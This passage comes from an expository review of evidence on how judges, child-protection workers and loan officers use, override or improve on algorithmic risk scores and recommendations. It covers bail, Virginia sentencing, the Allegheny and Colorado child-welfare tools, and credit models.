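In Albright's model, the judge compares the expected losses from demanding money bail and from leniency. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the defendants who face money bail can't pay and stay in jail, and that the judge counts each such detention as a loss of one unit. The expected loss from demanding money bail is then 0.5. Releasing someone who goes on to misbehave brings the judge five units of blame, so the expected loss from leniency is 5 × p, where p is the probability of misconduct. The judge is lenient when p is below 10%. If the recommendation takes away some of the blame, so that a bad release counts as only three units, this threshold rises to about 17%, even though the judge's prediction hasn't changed.

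Albright's supporting examples include judges in New York who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and a prosecutor faced calls for removal partly because the low bail had gone against the man's risk assessment.

The Kentucky data count against the idea that recommendations work only by conveying predictions, but they don't show that blame explains the effect. Judges may have read the recommendation as the legislature's view of how to weigh liberty against risk, and deferred to it as they would to other laws. They also had to give a reason for departing from it, a small nuisance in a call that lasts minutes. McLaughlin and Spiess, in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model the recommendation more generally as a default that decision-makers prefer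 not to abandon, and Albright elsewhere describes the finding just as broadly, as a change in "the cost of certain decisions". Blame would be the more convincing explanation if the effect were larger among judges about to face an election.

A judge may agree with a tool to avoid blame without trusting it. Evidence that the tool is inaccurate might not change that judge's behaviour, but it should change the behaviour of one with automation bias. One of the main reasons for keeping a person in the process is to have someone accountable for the outcome, and a reviewer who can blame the recommendation is less accountable.

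The same pressure can favour detention. In 2017, the US immigration enforcement agency changed its risk tool so that it no longer recommended release. According to Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though such recommendations had become much more common. Supervisors also more often overruled officers' decisions to release people. Albright cites a 50% fall in the release rate but points out that the tool's predictions changed at the same time. Unlike in Kentucky, the effect of the changed recommendations therefore can't be separated from that of the changed predictions.

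### Judges and the algorithm at the same release rate

Albright measured how a recommendation changes decisions, but not whether it improves them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) asked whether judges improve on a risk tool when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges receive a report with two risk scores, a recommendation to release or detain, and details that the algorithm doesn't use, such as a description of the alleged offence. They usually decide from this report before the hearing, which lasts less than five minutes. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

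Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, to separate differences in prediction from differences in threshold. If a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, the comparison group is the 80 with the lowest algorithmic risk scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but prefers a different threshold will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any difference in the rates must come from releasing different people.

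The algorithm would release some defendants whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows how they would have behaved. To estimate this, the researchers relied on the fact that judges on the same shift receive similar cases more or less at random. If a judge releases nearly all defendants below a certain risk score, the misconduct rate among those released is close to the rate for the whole group. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate in the group against the misconduct rate among those released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a series of score cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed.

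By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Of all the judges, 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. On average, the judges' overrides raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. Angelova and colleagues give the same main results in the version for the *Review of Economic Studies*.

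These shares have large standard errors. The share of judges who beat the algorithm could be anywhere from almost none to about a fifth, and the share who did worse than chance could be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all. But judges who did worse than their peers in the first half of their cases also tended to do worse in the second half, so the differences between judges are not just luck.

The comparison with chance depends on an estimate that 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone. Out of every 100 defendants, the judges released 83, of whom 15.9%, or about 13.2, committed misconduct. Releasing all 100 would have led to 14.7 cases, so jailing the other 17 prevented only about 1.5. This implies that the jailed defendants were less risky on average than the released ones. If the true overall rate were one point higher, which is one standard error,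 jailing the 17 would have prevented 2.5 cases, and they would still have been no riskier than the released defendants. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the typical judge picked out dangerous defendants little better than chance, but it is less certain that most judges did worse than chance.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, and they did not differ detectably in experience, politics, gender, race or legal training. Police work was the only background characteristic clearly linked to performance. Former officers were less likely to be in the better group, but this could be a coincidence because the researchers tested several characteristics.

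Both groups used the recorded facts in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the information available to the algorithm, and the two sets of predicted decisions led to nearly identical misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than their predicted ones, while the other judges' were less accurate. The difference therefore seems to come from how they used contextual information. The weaker judges held a missing telephone number or an out-of-state address against defendants, although neither predicts misconduct very well. They also gave too little weight to court staff's warnings that a defendant was a threat to others, which do predict misconduct.

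The better judges also set different conditions. They demanded money about 10 percentage points less often from defendants with the same score, and ordered supervision or drug and alcohol treatment more often. If treatment or supervision helps people stay out of trouble, these judges may have lowered the risk, not just estimated it more accurately. The comparison can't separate these two explanations because it treats each defendant's behaviour after release as fixed. Choosing suitable conditions would be a contribution that judges can make and a tool that recommends only release or detention can't.

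The group of better judges may well include some who did not beat the algorithm, because the researchers counted a judge as better if the estimated chance that the judge did worse than the algorithm was below 90%.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Every judge in that city saw the risk scores, so the comparison can't show whether the scores helped them. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, could test this because the researchers randomly chose which cases came with a score. The scores came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses the defendant's age and criminal history and leads to a recommendation for or against cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial, about 40% of the cases enrolled.

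Judges matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they couldn't see it and in 75.5% when they could, according to an earlier version of a paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised the agreement rate by only 5.6 percentage points.

The extra agreement didn't make the decisions detectably better or worse. The researchers couldn't know how people given cash bail would have behaved without it, so they relied on the random assignment. Because of that assignment, the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without cash bail is about the same in both groups. Each of these defendants is either released without cash bail, which the court records show, or given cash bail unnecessarily, which nobody can observe directly. If one group has ten more successful releases, it must therefore have about ten fewer cases of unnecessary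 cash bail.

The tool never decided bail alone, but the researchers knew what it had recommended for every defendant, so they could calculate the best and worst results it could have produced. Even in the best case, the tool would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges did. The comparison of releases followed by a new arrest was inconclusive.

Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that replacing judges with the tool would make decisions less accurate, but their evidence depends on how the errors are weighted. The judges were clearly better only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new arrest. If the two are equally bad, the overall result is ambiguous. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting between 0.01 and 100. The researchers also asked Llama 3, a language model, for decisions based on the tool's inputs. Like the tool's,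 its decisions were harsher than the judges'. That is weak evidence about today's much stronger models, or about a model with access to the full case file.

### Why the two comparisons differ

Angelova and colleagues found that most judges would do worse than an algorithm, while Ben-Michael and colleagues found signs that judges do better. The studies covered different tools, cities and outcomes, but the difference in benchmarks alone could explain the conflict. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release as many people as the judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Dane County tool at its own threshold, which was stricter than the judges' and led it to recommend cash bail in about 36% of cases, while judges imposed it in about 25%. A stricter threshold nearly always means more unnecessary bail, even when the tool ranks defendants by risk well.

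Both findings could be true of a single court. In an invented example, 250 of 1,000 defendants would commit a new offence if released without cash bail.

| | Cash bail imposed | Unnecessary bail | Releases followed by an offence | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 170 | 170 | 340 |
| Tool at its own threshold | 360 | 240 | 130 | 370 |
| Tool at the judge's rate | 250 | 160 | 160 | 320 |

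The tool makes fewer errors of both kinds at the judge's own rate, so the judge fails the test that Angelova and colleagues used. At its own threshold, the tool leads to more unnecessary bail and more errors in total, so the judge does well by the Dane County comparison. But someone who considers unnecessary bail less than about 0.57 times as bad as a release followed by an offence would prefer the tool even at its own threshold. A court would do best here to keep the tool's ranking and change its threshold.

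We don't know whether Dane County is such a court, because Ben-Michael and colleagues didn't report the tool's performance at the judges' rate. Neither study shows complementarity for judges in general. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from a wider set of studies that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. Kentucky's change in leniency was unusually large, and it followed a recommendation written into law rather than a new score.

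### Aims that the measure leaves out

All these comparisons measure decisions by what the defendant does after release, but a judge may reasonably care about other things too. Suppose a judge thinks that releasing someone who commits an offence is four times as bad as jailing someone needlessly. The threshold formula gives 1/(1 + 4), so the judge detains anyone with a risk above 20%. If the defendant is a parent of small children, the judge considers needless detention twice as harmful, and the threshold rises to 2/(2 + 4), or 33%. The judge therefore releases a parent with a 30% risk and jails a childless defendant with a 25% risk. If misconduct is the only measure, that is the wrong order, and the judge will do worse than the algorithm despite predicting both risks perfectly.

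Comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate does not solve this omitted-payoff problem. The comparison accounts for a judge's general leniency or strictness, but not for a threshold that differs from one defendant to the next.

Angelova and colleagues reply first that the city's judges may legally consider only the risk of misconduct. This is a good reason to say that the judges fell short of their mandate. It doesn't show that they were bad at prediction, since some of them may have pursued other aims anyway. The researchers therefore tested several such aims:

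- Judges might care more about violence than about missed court dates. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.
- Judges might accept more misconduct to treat racial groups more equally. But the judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk.
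- Judges might favour certain kinds of defendant. Within groups of similar race, age, education or seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges still did worse.

The last check is the most informative. A judge who favours young people but otherwise predicts as well as the algorithm should match it when the comparison includes only young people, but most judges didn't. The check can't account for values that depend on facts missing from the data, such as whether the defendant cares for a child, and the judge in the example above would still fail it.

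The comparison with random release also narrows the range of aims that could explain the result. A judge who released people for reasons unrelated to risk would do about as well as chance. To do worse than chance on purpose, a judge would have to favour people who happen to be riskier than average, which is possible.

Other behaviour is hard to defend as a difference in values. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The better judges showed no such reaction. Angelova and colleagues treat this as an overreaction to a vivid but uninformative event. Albright suggests that the judges may also be trying to avoid blame, because a recent crime by someone on release makes leniency riskier for them. In that case they have an aim that the measure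 leaves out, but that aim is self-protection, not a public value that anyone would want to preserve.

### Youth in Virginia sentencing

Judges have more legitimate aims in sentencing than in bail decisions, because they may consider how much punishment a person deserves as well as the risk of another crime. *Assessing Risk* explains that Virginia abolished parole in 1994 and adopted risk scores to keep some nonviolent offenders out of prison and make room for violent offenders serving longer terms. Garrett and Monahan report in *Judging Risk* that 46% of the offenders assessed with the nonviolent score in 2016 counted as low risk and qualified for an alternative to prison.

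Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that Virginia's judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but detected no improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. In the 2019 version, they report that judges consistently departed from the recommendations by being lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely than others to reoffend. This leniency would look like a serious error to an evaluator who counted only new crimes, but it fits the courts' long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a milder sentence.

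Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. Fewer people would have gone to prison, but young offenders would have received longer sentences. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much less blame young offenders deserve, which can't be determined from data on reoffending. But if judges largely agree on how much leniency youth deserves, the state could set a more lenient cut-off for young offenders in the recommendations.

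The Virginia judges' leniency toward young offenders seems to reflect a value because many judges share it, it persists across cases, and they could state it openly as a rule. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the judges might all be underestimating how often young offenders commit new crimes. A researcher could test this by comparing young offenders only with each other. If judges are lenient because of youth, they should still distinguish between riskier and safer young offenders.

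A more direct test would be to give judges the relevant statistics and see whether their decisions change. Judges who hold a missing telephone number against a defendant would presumably stop if they learned that it predicts almost nothing, but those who are lenient with young people because they consider them less to blame would continue even after seeing young people's reoffending rates.

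## Child-protection workers with risk scores

Child-protection workers, like judges setting bail, can harm people by acting or by failing to act. A needless investigation frightens and stigmatises a family, and a missed one can leave a child in danger. Both groups see risk scores, but the evidence on what child-protection workers add is more encouraging than most of the evidence on judges' overrides.

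### The hotline decision

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a hotline worker takes a report about a child, looks up the family in the county's records and recommends whether to send an investigator. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation for some reports, such as those of sexual abuse. Since August 2016, workers have also seen a score from 1 to 20 for the other reports, which are mostly about neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool calculates the score from data such as earlier reports and criminal records.

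The first version predicted how likely the child was to be removed from home within two years if the county investigated, and how likely someone was to report the child again if it didn't. Workers saw the higher of the two scores. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the county's Department of Human Services explains that later versions predict only removal, because a high score for a repeat report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Removal is a firmer sign of danger than a repeat report, but officials decide whether to remove a child, so the model partly predicts their decisions.

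A removal score of 18 or more also triggered a "mandatory" flag, which workers could override only with a supervisor's approval. The flag was therefore a recommendation as well as a prediction.

### A fault that tested the workers

Until December 2017, a fault sometimes made the tool's database queries return zeros instead of real information, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right. The county later recalculated them all, so De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, could compare the score each worker saw with the score the tool should have displayed.

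The fault therefore made it possible to test whether workers were rubber-stamping the scores. Suppose two families both have a displayed score of 12, but the second family's score should have been 17. A worker who relies only on the score will treat them alike, but one who also reads the records and considers the caller's report is more likely to recommend investigating the second family.

| Cases | Share investigated |
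|---|---|
| Correct score high enough for a flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score high enough for a flag, after the tool | 71% |
| All cases with a displayed flag | 66% |
| Cases with a flag displayed by mistake | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | about 30% |

The first two rows show that workers' decisions moved closer to the tool's scores, while the overall share of cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. The last two rows are the best evidence against rubber-stamping. After investigation, the county also offered services to more than half of the families whose scores in this range were too low, compared with 15% of the others. The workers' extra concern about these families seems to have been justified.

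The evidence on mistaken flags is weaker. Workers followed them nine percentage points less often than flags in general, but the difference could easily be chance, since Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), in a fuller version of *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, count only 41 such cases. They also found signs that a mistaken flag made an investigation more likely and that these investigations led to services less often. That would be automation bias, but there are too few cases to establish it. Workers may well have discounted the mistaken flags somewhat and still given them too much weight.

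Fogliato and colleagues found that families whose scores the fault lowered were riskier than other families with the same correct score. A worker who never looked at the score would therefore also have investigated them more often and passed the test. The results show that workers used other information, but not that they noticed a particular score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault itself if the tool had displayed the data behind each score.

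### The racial gap with and without workers

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the Allegheny workers' decisions with a hypothetical rule of investigating every family with a score of 15 or more. Under that rule, workers would have investigated 71% of Black children and 51% of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 points.

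After the county supplied corrected data, Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the calculations in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The gaps became 17.9 points for the tool alone and 7.1 for workers with the tool. The tool alone had been more accurate in the first analysis (51.0% versus 46.5%), but workers with the tool were more accurate in the second (50.4% versus 48.4%). The researchers no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate.

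In the corrected data, the rule would have selected nearly 60% of Black and white children for investigation, while workers investigated about 47%. This difference in thresholds doesn't explain the result, although a similar difference complicated the comparison of judges with the bail tool in Dane County. If the county had investigated only the families that qualified for a mandatory flag, which included about 27% of these children, the racial gap would still have been nearly 12 points. When Fogliato and colleagues had the tool select the same share of cases as the workers investigated, the gap between cases involving a Black child and other cases was 15 points for the tool and 9 for the workers.

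A smaller gap isn't necessarily better, since one group of children may face more danger than another. The same researchers' figures also show a gap of about 9 points in workers' decisions before the tool arrived, so workers mainly kept the tool from widening it. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used a longer run of data and found that the gap fell by 3.3 points, from about 11, after the tool was introduced. The fall was concentrated among high-risk reports, many of which the tool sends for investigation by default. Two of these researchers helped develop the tool. They call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical because the county never meant to use it without people.

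### The reasons workers gave

In July 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors. These workers departed from the score for several kinds of reasons.

| Reason or example | What the worker contributes |
|---|---|
| The score takes too little account of the new report, even one that a father killed the mother in front of the children | A fact about the family |
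| An anonymous caller repeats an allegation that the county has just investigated and dismissed | A fact about the family |
| A child with a score of 20 is already in custody, so an investigation would achieve nothing | A fact about the family |
| Families who use public services leave more records than those who pay for private therapy | A claim that the model is wrong |
| People report Black families too readily | A claim that the data are biased |
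| A parent who swears at a child has not harmed the child enough to justify an investigation | A value |

Most of these are facts or checkable claims, though some of the claims may be mistaken. Several workers believed that the tool overestimated the risk for families with more public records, but according to county documents cited by Cheng and colleagues, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45% of families.

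Facts and values are sometimes hard to separate. The researchers' article for GroupLens, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), quotes a worker who dismissed a ten-year-old prison term as irrelevant to the present. The worker may have meant that old convictions don't predict harm to children, which the county could test, or that it is unfair to hold an old sentence against a parent, which data couldn't settle. Similarly, whether people over-report Black families is a question of fact, but trying to offset the effect is a choice about fairness.

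One supervisor described the smaller racial gap as "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews can't establish why the gap was smaller, because they took place three years after the decisions in the data, when workers were using a newer version of the tool.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial that tested whether a risk score makes children safer. The trial ran in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided whether to investigate. For a random set of households, they could also see a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of entering foster care within two years. The score didn't use the new allegation and came with no recommendation. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

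In the paper's latest version (February 2026), children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The standard error implies a range from about 43% fewer to 2% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The January 2025 version by Grimon and Mills reported a 29% reduction. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment also fell, by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not how to combine them. All six fell, which makes a real benefit likely, though its size is uncertain.

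The evidence that the score reduced disparities is weaker still. The estimated differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income shrank by 50–80%, but none of these changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to a software problem. Without the score, teams investigated Black children with below-median risk 60 percentage points more often than other children at that level, but the rates were similar when teams had the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in one of the groups compared.

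### Attention without obedience

The Colorado teams investigated about 30% of reports whether or not they could see the risk score, and they didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. An evaluator looking only at the agreement rate might have concluded that the tool had no effect.

Yet the teams chose different children. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children they investigated, instead of 6%. Children the teams did not investigate also had somewhat fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards, though this result is less certain. Sending investigators to riskier children would lower harm among those not investigated even if investigations were useless. But harm fell across the whole group, so the investigations themselves probably helped.

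The teams' notes suggest how this happened. When teams had the score, their notes mentioned custody or other children in the family, and included words about timing such as "new" and "prior", each about 4 percentage points more often. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history, so workers could focus more on the new allegation and what had changed. The benefits were concentrated in complex cases, including those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, which fits this explanation. But Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any number on the screen would have had the same effect by reminding teams to consider the family's history.

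Workers may also have passed over high scores because a prediction of risk doesn't show how much an investigation would help. Suppose one child has a 40% chance of serious harm, but an investigator visited last month and another visit would lower it only to 39%. A second child has a 15% chance, which a visit would lower to 8%. Visiting the second child would prevent more harm, despite the lower score. In Colorado, 30% of children with the highest score had been through an investigation in the previous year. A worker who overrides such a score may accept the prediction and share the agency's values, but also predict how much another visit would change.

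Grimon and Mills conclude that workers and the algorithm did better together than either would alone. Random assignment supports the comparison with workers alone. The algorithm didn't decide alone for any group of families, partly because the law requires some investigations whatever the score, so the researchers estimated the best results that investigating the highest-scoring 30% could have produced. Under plausible assumptions about the benefits of an investigation, teams with the score did slightly better than this estimate, but the difference was within the margin of error, so the trial doesn't establish that they outperform the algorithm alone.

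Similar tools have had different effects elsewhere. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, in which supervisors of investigations received risk scores. The supervisors ordered more services and foster-care placements for the highest-risk children, and later reports of maltreatment fell. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) examines a western county where a technical limitation made scores available to morning teams but not afternoon teams. The scores slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports and had no detectable effect on investigations of higher-risk ones, and their influence declined over time.

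### Why the workers caught errors

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several conditions that may have helped the Allegheny workers. They could open the full records and knew what the caller had said, they had time to look, many had learned the job before the tool existed, and they could disagree with it. The researchers tested none of these conditions separately, and the other evidence only partly fills the gap:

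- **Access to the case file.** The Colorado teams had the records with or without the score, so that trial can't show what would happen without them.
- **Time.** The benefits in Colorado were concentrated in discussions of at least 15 minutes. But teams talk longer about difficult cases, so this doesn't show that extra time helps.
- **Training.** *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) examines how hotline workers' experience relates to their agreement with the scores. That leaves open whether experience helps them catch errors, and workers who have never done the job without a score may be worse at it.
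- **Authority to disagree.** The mandatory flag made disagreement harder, and workers may have followed mistaken flags too often. With only 41 cases, and no random assignment of flags, this is a hint at most.

Feedback probably wasn't the reason, because Allegheny's screeners had little chance to discover which scores had been wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the screeners didn't learn what happened to families after making their recommendations.

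The type of error probably mattered too. When the Allegheny tool missed part of a family's history, a worker could find the correct information by opening the file. Judges who override a properly calculated bail score have to predict a stranger's behaviour better than the model does, which is much harder. The Allegheny evidence therefore gives more reason to trust people to catch faulty inputs than to improve on sound predictions. An automatic check for family records that had suddenly turned to zeros might also have caught this fault.

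## Loan officers and credit models

Unlike Allegheny's screeners, lenders eventually learn how their decisions turned out, because they can see whether borrowers repay. Lending is therefore one of the better places to measure what a person adds to a model.

### Hard and soft information

Hard information is anything a lender records as numbers or categories, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by talking to borrowers and people who know them, such as why sales fell last spring or whether a daughter would help with the repayments. A credit model can process thousands of pieces of hard information, but it can use soft information only if somebody codes it first. Soft information is a kind of contextual information, like the clinical history that CheXpert didn't have.

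Officers handle hard information much worse than a model does. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that officers at a small-business lender in China used only a few of the useful figures and concentrated on striking ones, such as a large jump in cash flow. But they also used these figures as red flags to decide where to ask more questions. A test of how well officers weigh the numbers would not measure that benefit.

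Repayment is a firmer standard than a specialist's opinion of an X-ray, but lenders observe it only for the loans they grant, so the selective-labels problem remains. Business lenders also tend to renegotiate troubled loans, so few borrowers formally default. A lender can make money from a risky borrower by charging more interest, although the higher rate may make repayment harder. Researchers therefore often compare profits as well as defaults.

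### Car loans with and without human underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) compared human underwriters, who assess applications and set loan terms, with full automation in car lending. Across 140,000 randomly assigned applications, the algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit each than the human underwriters' loans. Borrowers defaulted on the algorithm's loans 6.8% less often, or about 93 defaults for every 100 with human underwriters.

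Jansen and colleagues found that human underwriters and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. As loans became riskier and more complex, the underwriters' results got much worse, while the algorithm's stayed fairly stable. This contradicts the common idea that machines should handle routine cases and leave the difficult ones to people.

Incentives caused some of the underwriters' underperformance. The gap was wider where their interests were most likely to conflict with their employer's. Car lenders bid against each other for borrowers, and an underwriter who wants to win the bid may offer too low a rate. The algorithm charged higher rates and still had fewer defaults, so it probably also matched loan terms to borrowers better. However, the 10.2% figure refers to profit per loan, and a lender's total profit also depends on how many borrowers accept the higher rates.

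The experiment compared people alone with an algorithm alone, so it shows that this lender had good reason to automate. It does not show what an underwriter could have added after seeing the algorithm's decision.

### A slider for adjusting the score

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied people working with a model at 428 companies that sell goods on credit. The companies used Credit2B, a service whose neural network predicts whether a business customer will pay late and converts the prediction into a recommended credit limit. The average company had more than 7,000 business customers, so it could hardly study each one.

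In late November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of these lenders a slider for moving each recommended limit up or down, and told them to use it to apply their expertise and private information. Lenders in both groups already departed somewhat from the recommendations, so the experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less.

Lenders with the slider departed further from the model but didn't lend more overall. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, and shifted credit towards customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, late payments fell 13% more among their customers than among the other lenders' customers. Customers counted as late if they were on schedule one month and up to 30 days overdue the next, which is much milder than defaulting on a car loan. The likelihood of bills going to debt collectors also fell more in the slider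 group.

The benefit came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for publicly listed companies or for private companies with accounts. This suggests that lenders helped when little public information was available and they could draw on their own dealings with the customer. Lenders were also more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most.

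The slider made payment worse among customers who bought from many competing suppliers. But total orders rose 68% more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. Although Costello and colleagues couldn't match the orders to individual customers, they suggest that lenders knowingly accepted more risk to win sales. The model predicted only payment, while the lenders also cared about future business.

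These results need some caution. Two months is a short follow-up, and the researchers hadn't registered their subgroups in advance, although they based them on earlier theory. Costello also sits on the advisory board of the company that runs Credit2B.

### Officers with the final decision

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided alone until 2020, an AI system decided alone from 2021 to mid-2023, and since then officers have made the final decision after seeing the AI's recommendation. The company brought officers back partly because regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, which limited how far the AI could offset high risks with high rates.

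In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 loan officers at one company approved in 2024. The AI analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigns the application at random to an officer, who meets the applicant online for about half an hour.

The officers often departed from the AI's recommendations. It had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved. On average, they also offered larger credit limits, lower interest rates and longer terms than it recommended. The average loan earned 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the AI's terms. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans.

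These figures depend heavily on how Chen and colleagues estimated the AI's profit. In their worked example, the AI recommends a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, the officer allows 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower draws 100,000. The researchers assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much and repaid just as reliably. On that assumption, the officer's loan earns 5,933 yuan and the AI's would have earned 3,491, but the AI's loan would have earned more per yuan lent (7.0% instead of 5.9%). Across the whole sample, the difference in profit also came mainly from loan size.

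The company could perhaps have gotten some of this gain without officers, by raising the AI's limits and having it refuse fewer people. Officers add more than that only if they can pick out the good borrowers among those the AI would refuse. To test this, researchers would need to know how well applicants would have repaid if both the AI and the officers rejected them. Those applicants never got loans, and Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping their applications.

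Comparisons between the approved loans are more informative, because errors in the estimate of the AI's profit matter less if they affect all loans similarly. Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments and the circumstances of each decision to see when officers added more or less profit.

| Feature of the loan or decision | Change in the officer's contribution, as a share of the amount lent |
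|---|---|
| Comments mention family support | +0.5 points |
| Comments explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +0.4 |
| Comments are unusually long | +0.4 |
| Comments discuss business prospects | +0.2 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | −1.0 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual for colleagues by that time of day | −0.7 |
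| Remote area, where officers rarely check on local staff | −0.6 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | −1.5 |
| Officer asks for documents the AI has already processed | −0.5 |
| Decision close to a public holiday | −0.4 |
| Decision in the busiest hours of the day | −0.2 |

Soft information improved decisions, but this benefit was smaller than the harm when the officer and applicant shared a home province. An officer may favour someone from home, and an officer who has fallen behind may approve doubtful loans to catch up. The company adds to the pressure to catch up by showing everyone's progress on a large screen. The researchers used busy hours and holidays as indicators of mental fatigue, and both were associated with worse decisions.

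Chen and colleagues also interpret two of these results as algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to rely on an algorithm even when it performs better, but that interpretation is less certain. Officers may do badly with borrowers who have several loans because such cases are complicated, as Jansen and colleagues found with car loans, rather than because they distrust the AI. An officer who asks to see a bank statement again may be checking something that came up in the meeting.

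In July 2024, the company began basing half of each officer's evaluation on the default rate of their loans. Comments about family support and business prospects were then associated with larger gains, and shared origins and remote areas with smaller losses. But the losses associated with falling behind colleagues, algorithm aversion and fatigue all grew. The company separated its lending and sales departments at about the same time, so the new evaluation may not have caused all of these changes.

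Soft information may also become less useful as applicants learn to produce it with AI. *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, which Tian Lu of Arizona State University summarises on his research page, reports an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 small-loan applications. When applicants had used language models for 15–30% of the applications, evaluators approved more of the qualified borrowers, and defaults didn't rise. At 60–75%, the applications read so much alike that evaluators put in less effort and made worse decisions. An officer who can question the applicant directly may be less affected.

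### What made evaluators question the model

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators first decided on a loan application alone, then saw an algorithm's recommendation and made a final decision. The researchers varied how much information the evaluators had about the applicant and whether the evaluators could see the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation.

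The final decisions were better than both the evaluators' first decisions and the algorithm's recommendations, which is complementarity in the strict sense. The algorithm was already very accurate. In *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, a 2026 Arizona State University interview, Lu explains that the gain came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected the algorithm's mistakes. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

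Evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more often, and to better effect, when its output seemed inconsistent. For instance, it might recommend refusing an applicant even though most of the factors it highlighted counted in the applicant's favour. Evaluators also disagreed more when they weighed the evidence differently from the algorithm, but this didn't improve the results.

Showing evaluators the rationale barely changed how often they disagreed but made their overrides more accurate, so the agreement rate would not have shown the improvement. According to Lu's summary, the rationale helped when evaluators had plenty of information about the applicant and hurt when they had little, perhaps because they then had nothing to check it against.

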